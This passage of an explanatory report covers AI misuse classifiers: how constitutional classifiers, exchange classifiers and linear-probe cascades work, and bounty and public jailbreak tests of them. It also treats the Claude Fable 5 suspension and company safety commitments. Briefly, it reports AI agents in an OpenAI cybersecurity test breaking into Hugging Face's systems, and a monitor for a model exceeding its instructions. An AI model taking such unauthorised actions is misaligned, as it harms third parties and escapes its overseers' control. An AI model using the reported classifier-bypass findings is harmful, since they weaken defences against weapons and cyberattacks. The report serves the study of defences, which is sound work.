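Here *s*ₖ is the score at token *k* alone, and the second part is the highest score so far. In the example, the highest scores so far are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so the false alarm also adds to the loss at the third token. Training can be unstable if it starts with the highest score, because only one token at a time provides a learning signal. The weight *ω* therefore starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

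An output classifier could still act too late, after the dangerous part is on screen. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. Where the output classifier had blocked an answer, they kept only the text up to that point. A language model judged 117 of these shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

### The first human test

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a programme that would pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of about 800 applicants to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, handled the reports.

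The participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered. Anthropic explained to participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers in a report had passed and then let them revise the report once.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist of facts that typically appeared when a model without safeguards answered the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

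None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and the most successful participant passed on six across all their reports. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from the low end of that interval.

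The grading probably made the system look weaker than it was, because many high-scoring answers contained facts from the checklist without being usable instructions. The payment rules had the opposite effect, because an answer needed only half the full detail to earn its reward and participants had little reason to go further. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since only four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 did on the easiest. Most importantly, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far from practical.

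One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after a flag, enough for a substantial paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded from flaws of this kind that an infrastructure bug can work as well as a jailbreak, so developers need to test the whole system from end to end.

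Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system and found that the classifiers provided nearly all of the protection against these prompts. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with ordinary safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training because participants had often changed the meaning of a question while trying to get it past the classifiers.

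### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks as successful attacks. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a simple model of a weapons project in which every step has to succeed. They assume a step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they also assume an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

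Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing the project falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about two in a million with a guarded one. Over three steps, it falls only from 86% to 46%. Partial jailbreaks are therefore a much bigger concern when the attacker is a trained scientist stuck on a few steps than a beginner who needs help with all of them.

Another assumption in the model is that a failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can often recover from a mistake by asking another question, so the real reduction could be far smaller. Willison's criticism is fair about what the test measured, but the ten questions were too few to show how much partial help would matter in practice.

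### The automated test and the public demonstration

The second version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues wrote many more rules describing harmless content, expanded the data augmentation and reset the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the classifiers guarded.

The researchers then tested the system on machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 10,000 of them according to Anthropic, including types that were absent from the training data. The system refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. No single type of attack got answers to all ten test questions. The classifiers also did better than the larger Sonnet model when it was prompted rather than trained to act as a classifier, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt. They increased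 refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

Unlike a fixed set of attacks, though, people can adapt to the defence. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

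Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline because it needed substantial changes for some of the questions. The other two entrants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

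The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and retrain the classifiers against new attacks.

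The two human tests took a similar number of hours, but only the public demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. The tests had different questions, rules and participants, so the refusal rate may not explain the whole difference. Still, the public demonstration is better evidence of how a usable system performs, because the prototype in the first test could not have gone into a product.

### Exchange classifiers

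Further testing found weaknesses in the two-classifier design. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a successor that changed the design in three stages, starting with the exchange classifier.

The original output classifier scored answers without the questions that prompted them. The exchange classifier scores both together, and it needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues gave their existing type of input classifier both sides of the conversation.

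This improved resistance, but the classifiers needed about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair because a fairly large model now had to process the answers as well as the prompts.

### The two-stage cascade

To reduce compute use, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of the more demanding one. The first stage checks every exchange, lets the answer go ahead if the score is low, and otherwise leaves the decision to the second stage. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user, so the developers can set a low threshold there and catch nearly everything suspicious.

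Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a general formula for the cost:

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the amounts of compute that the first and second stages use on one exchange, and *f* is the fraction of exchanges that reaches the second stage. They calculate *f* from harmless traffic alone, since harmful requests are rare enough to ignore.

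In the two-stage system, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost is:

*C* = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore uses about 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. Although the first stage uses less compute per input, it accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or 77%, because it checks all the traffic.

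Halving the share of traffic that reaches the second stage would reduce total compute from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the first stage's compute would reduce the total to 0.27. A developer who wants a cascade that uses much less compute therefore needs a first stage that uses much less.

A cascade also has a security drawback, because the second stage never checks a prompt that the first stage scores as harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage, and that tests on a fixed set of prompts might not show it.

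### Linear probes

Cunningham and colleagues found their cheaper first stage inside the guarded model. A linear probe turns that model's activations at each token into a probability of harm:

*p*ₖ = *σ*(*w* · *a*ₖ + *b*)

The activations at token *k* form a long list of numbers, *a*ₖ. The probe multiplies each number by the matching weight in an equally long list, *w*, then adds up the results and a constant, *b*. The function *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets only *w* and *b*, so the guarded model doesn't change. The guarded model has already done most of the computation, so running the probe adds very little.

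Two additions improved the probe, one of which is smoothing. During training, the probe averages its raw scores (the totals before *σ*) over 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. In use, it saves memory by keeping a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

The other addition deals with a problem caused by labeling each conversation as a whole. Two conversations might have the same harmless opening, with only one later turning to weapons. With an ordinary loss, the opening would count as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it a score of about 0.5.

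Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's penalty in proportion to exp(*z*ₖ/*τ*), where *z*ₖ is the smoothed raw score and *τ* controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. They set *τ* to 1, so a token with a raw score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a raw score of −4. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for giving the harmless opening a low score, even when the conversation later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still incurs a heavy penalty.

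On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human tests, the probe caught more attacks than the first-stage classifier it was meant to replace. It did nearly as well as the second-stage classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe's scores resembled the Haiku classifier's less than another ordinary classifier's did, so the probe and the Haiku classifier were less likely to miss the same attack. Cunningham and colleagues chose how to weight the two scores using the same exchanges on which they reported results, which would make the combination look slightly better than it is. Weighting the scores equally worked almost as well, so the exaggeration is probably small.

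In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a Haiku classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a relative compute of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, consistent with the roughly eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

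Google DeepMind found similar benefits in a different field. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade allows prompts that the probe scores very low, flags those it scores very high, and uses a language model to decide the rest. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone while using it for less than 10% of prompts, though the margin of error was wide.

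Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a small harmful passage can get lost among thousands of harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by having the probe pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over the whole prompt. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence, but Google still considered probes useful enough to put into Gemini.

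### How the four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues used bounty programmes to test each stage of their work and a rebuilt version of the original two-classifier design. Participants had eight CBRN questions, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Queries by participants | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand queries |
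|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |
| Cascade with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 |

The rate fell by more than half with the exchange classifier and stayed about the same when the cascade reduced the compute needed. The final system had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

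There are too few findings to rank the newer designs. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk findings on average. If findings occur independently, there is about a 12% chance of getting one or none, so the final system's result could be partly luck. The evidence for the two-stage cascade is somewhat stronger. At the original rate, participants in its test would have made between ten and eleven findings on average, but they made five.

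The tests also used different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. For the last two designs, they replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with grading checklists. These changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the lower rates.

Universal jailbreaks were rare. Four of the 13 findings against the original design produced answers to all eight questions with half the full detail, after an average of 27 hours of work each. One finding against the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme managed this against the final system.

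Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, which matches the result of the February 2025 demonstration. The four universal jailbreaks in the paper come from later tests of the rebuilt version, which protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. At least some of those tests were probably part of the programme described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on the same model. Someone who read only the summary would think the original design held up better than it did.

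Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak of the two-stage cascade in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. They add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The table excludes those jailbreaks, so its rates reflect only what bounty participants could find. A determined group with more skill and better tools could find more.

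A successful jailbreak may still make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by testing Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. The researchers expected attackers to find jailbreaks that reduced capabilities less. By May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported an attack that evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts, depending on the Claude model. The attack reduced the model's capabilities by less than 5%.

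## The view that company commitments and government pressure drove adoption

Anthropic promised stronger safeguards before it had a model that needed them. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it has measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. If a company that has made such a promise then trains a much more capable model, it can hold the model back, rewrite the promise or build the safeguards. Only building the safeguards lets it sell the model and keep the promise. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI built their classifiers to meet these commitments, and they moved quickly from research to deployment because they needed the classifiers to release their models.

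Some direct evidence supports this view. Sharma and colleagues write in a first-page footnote to their paper that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its scaling policy. They describe their goal as safeguards that would allow models with advanced scientific abilities to be widely deployed. OpenAI likewise says its framework has "already guided us through other capability transitions", and gives the biology safeguards of June 2025 as an example.

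As this view predicts, the main steps at the two companies cluster around risky releases and government intervention:

| Date | Model | Trigger | What the developer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that it would give significant help with CBRN weapons | Constitutional classifiers for biological weapons |
| Mid-2025 | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI treated both as highly capable in biology and chemistry | A two-tier biology monitor |
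| February and March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI treated both as highly capable in cybersecurity | Safeguards against cyber misuse |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic wanted to offer the public a class of model it had kept to selected partners | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation |
| Late June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | US export controls | A further cybersecurity classifier |
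| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI gave it the top risk rating for cybersecurity | A monitor for the model's own misconduct |

Every step has a plausible trigger, but the pattern looks neat partly because of how companies publish. They describe their safeguards in documents released with new models, so almost any safeguard will seem to arrive with a release. The details of each case are better evidence than the timing.

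### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all the company's models ran under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic says ASL-3 protections are also necessary when it has not yet established that a model is far enough below that threshold.

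On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 protections for the first time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to CBRN weapons. Some of the outside specialists who tested it also reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less and did not come near the level of concern.

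After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expected its next models to approach the threshold for stronger protections. It decided then to apply those protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed they were necessary, so that they would be working before it had to rely on them. It also reserved the right to turn them off if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Anthropic would have had less reason to keep that option if it had wanted the classifiers for their own sake.

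Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers "central" to the ASL-3 protections against misuse. At launch they covered less than the policy did, screening only for content related to biological weapons. Their constitution described forbidden content, permitted content, and a third group of uses that might be legitimate but could also help a weapons project. The main aim was still to stop universal jailbreaks, so Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

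Several other measures supported the classifiers. Slower monitors checked conversations afterwards. They could use more computing power, which made them more accurate, but they ran too late to stop an answer. Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to respond to each new jailbreak it learned of by having a language model write many similar ones and retraining the classifier on them, within days or weeks depending on the threat. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocks.

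Opus 4 came out 111 days after the constitutional classifiers paper. The classifiers ran on the model from its first day, with exceptions only for vetted customers, so the adoption lag is 111 days for both first production use and default use. The work took longer than that. Anthropic was already recruiting outsiders to attack a prototype in the summer of 2024, which fits the idea that the company was preparing for a model it did not yet have.

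### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

In mid-2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can research a question online and act on websites for its user. OpenAI's framework rates dangerous capabilities at levels that include High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could help a novice make or acquire a known biological threat and use it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and under the framework OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

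OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous biology requests, and then put a monitor with two tiers around it:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a piece of text has anything to do with biology. If not, the check ends there.
2. If the text is about biology, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, takes over. It decides which category of biological content the answer belongs to and whether the user may see it.

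OpenAI lists three main categories. Weaponisation covers help with hardly any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations. A question about how vaccines work would therefore go to the second tier and be classified as harmless, while a question about train times would not reach that tier. The monitor ran on all of the AI agent's traffic and scanned the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

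OpenAI reported these results:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two recall figures come from different tests, so multiplying them, which gives about 80%, is not a reliable way to estimate how much dangerous content the whole system catches. OpenAI measured the first tier on text resembling ordinary traffic, after setting the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. It measured the second on deliberately hard cases labeled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. Recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher. OpenAI chose to accept the low precision because it preferred blocking some harmless answers to missing dangerous ones.

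The results for the agent without its monitor show why OpenAI wanted another layer of protection. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the trained model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. OpenAI relied on the monitor and account bans to deal with the other 12.1%. A company that has made a promise about the final level of risk cannot easily ignore a gap like that.

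Governments acted as testers at this stage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both attacked prototypes before release. OpenAI gave the UK institute the monitor's written reasoning and the text of its policies, which ordinary users cannot see. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all.

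OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards. It treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had treated ChatGPT agent, and guarded it with the same kind of monitor.

### OpenAI's safeguards for cyberattacks

OpenAI repeated the pattern in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in that field. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model released in March, built on those for GPT-5.3 Codex. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the guarded model's internal activations as Anthropic's linear probes do.

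GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The delay is strong evidence for the commitment view, because delays cost money and a company would have little reason to accept one for safeguards it considered optional.

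OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that now covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first tier combines activation classifiers with updated versions of the older topical classifiers, and text flagged by any of them goes to the second tier. The second tier is a specially trained reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model OpenAI had released for other companies. For higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also interrupt Astra mid-answer. The text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether it is harmful, and the answer then either resumes or ends.

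SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the classifiers, so they do not show how much the classifiers contributed.

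Astra also came with a misalignment monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for instance by moving sensitive data without permission. The monitor runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation, but harm may occur before it does. On some interfaces that other companies use to reach Astra, the monitor cannot pause a conversation or does not run at all.

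OpenAI added this monitor partly because its plans for a model rated Critical had to cover cyber harm that the model caused on its own. It was also responding to an accident in which AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in to tighten its controls. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used what it had learned in Astra's safeguards.

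OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the family on 22 September. It rated them High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra, and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models. The technology for stronger monitoring already existed, so the difference in protection followed the difference in rating. Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier by tying its new classifiers to Opus 4.

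Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

Before that launch, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of the larger model with different safeguards. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused all such requests throughout testing. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one even without the classifiers. For a short time before release, the classifiers had therefore made up for a failure in the model's own training, which is the kind of protection both companies' frameworks seek by requiring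 several layers of safeguards.

Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But the cases in which a risk rating visibly led to a classifier come from Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies with detailed frameworks and large safety teams. A better test would compare them with developers that had promised less. If those developers adopted similar classifiers just as quickly, the promises would look much less important.

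### Claude Fable 5: launch, suspension and return

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave access only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend computer systems or supply critical software. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before the public launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

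The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June with classifiers for three areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** These classifiers cover the exploitation of software flaws and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network after breaking in.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a small set of questions related to biological weapons. The new ones blocked most requests in both fields, partly because the underlying model had beaten specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus.
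- **Distillation.** This means using a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Anthropic argued that the resulting copies could spread dangerous capabilities without the safeguards.

Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted many false positives in exchange for an earlier release. The company's commitments may not be the only reason for the distillation classifier. It also protects Anthropic's business, since a competitor that copies Fable saves much of the cost of developing a model.

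Fable was available for three days after its launch. Nolan (2026) reconstructs what happened from several media reports in the Fortune article *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

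On Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

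The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the concern.

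The order also came during an existing dispute between the administration and Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. If the dispute influenced the order, the episode is weak evidence of how the government would respond to a bypass of another company's classifiers.

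Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the company's tests of other models on the same material. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

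This is a good answer to the charge that the bypass had given people a dangerous new tool, but a weaker answer to the worry that the safeguards had failed to stop something they were supposed to stop. Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached only Fable's safety margin of probably harmless requests, not the dangerous capabilities behind it. It added that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, the release of new frontier models would essentially halt.

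Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time but produces more false positives in ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Tom's Hardware reports that it did so before the government lifted the controls. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

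By Anthropic's account, the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, so the new classifier had little misuse to prevent, but the company still built it within 18 days. This is the clearest known case of a government changing what a classifier blocks. It is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic adopted classifiers, because Fable had launched with them before the order and Opus 4 had used them a year earlier.

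As part of the settlement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. An administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. If that holds, other developers will also have to satisfy officials about their safeguards, whatever their own frameworks contain.

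### The draft scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

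An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain.** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? The top score is for help that would significantly speed up an expert.
- **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
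- **Discoverability.** How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? One that is already public gets the full score.

The total determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example when the problem has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

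By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that finding would also rate at or near CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic, whose model the government had suspended, thus drafted a scale on which the reason for the suspension hardly counts. Still, it is sensible to judge a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's options, and outsiders can check the comparison with other models.

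Because the baseline moves, however, one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone. As other companies release stronger models, the same jailbreak of Fable becomes less severe, even if those models have poor safeguards. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to what its classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while the company regards help with easier ones as mostly useful to defenders.

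OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system. Anthropic proposes to use its scale to decide how fast to respond, and would start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their rating. If governments accepted such a scale, they would have a stated threshold for intervening, and developers would know in advance which classifier failures could force them to withdraw a product.

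### Law and business customers

The export control directive was legally binding and barred a group of people from using two models. It did not order Anthropic to run a classifier, and Anthropic decided how to fix the problem. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, the president had issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Anthropic had worked with several departments while the government developed the approach behind the order, and later agreed to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order set up. The common standard that Anthropic now wants to develop with the government and other companies would be voluntary.

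Anthropic has also asked for binding rules. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and it objected that the June directive followed no such process. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government. That risk is real, because a company that expects a suspension if it reports a weakness in its classifiers has a reason not to look for weaknesses.

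Business customers want capable models, and a developer bound by a safety framework cannot sell them its best one until the safeguards are ready. Commercial demand therefore indirectly supports building classifiers, and Fable shows how strong the incentive can be. Anthropic had the model class in April but could sell it only to a few partners. It opened the class to the public, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, as soon as it judged the safeguards good enough.

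The burden also falls on customers. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable and similar models for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". Vetted biomedical and security organisations want exemptions from the classifiers, and both companies have created programmes to grant these. When Fable went offline, a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a tool they were using.

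Some signs point to direct customer demand for monitoring. OpenAI lets business customers receive automatic alerts when its monitor flags Astra for possibly acting outside its instructions, so their own security teams can investigate. Companies that serve many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one abuser without cutting off the whole company. These features make monitoring more useful to customers, but they do not show that customers asked for classifiers against weapons or cyberattacks.

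Amazon's role was unusual because it sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also gave the warning that set off the suspension. Large resellers with government customers of their own may prove as important a source of pressure as the government.

### Why the commitments do not explain the choice of classifiers

The main objection to this view is that the companies promised an outcome and left the method open. Under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a model must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show this, the company has to meet seven criteria:

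1. It maps the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically.
2. It builds several layers of defence.
3. It shows through red teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.
4. It finds and repairs weaknesses promptly.
5. It monitors whether the system stays within the accepted level of risk.
6. It sets rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.
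7. It documents how the model will meet the other criteria on partners' systems.

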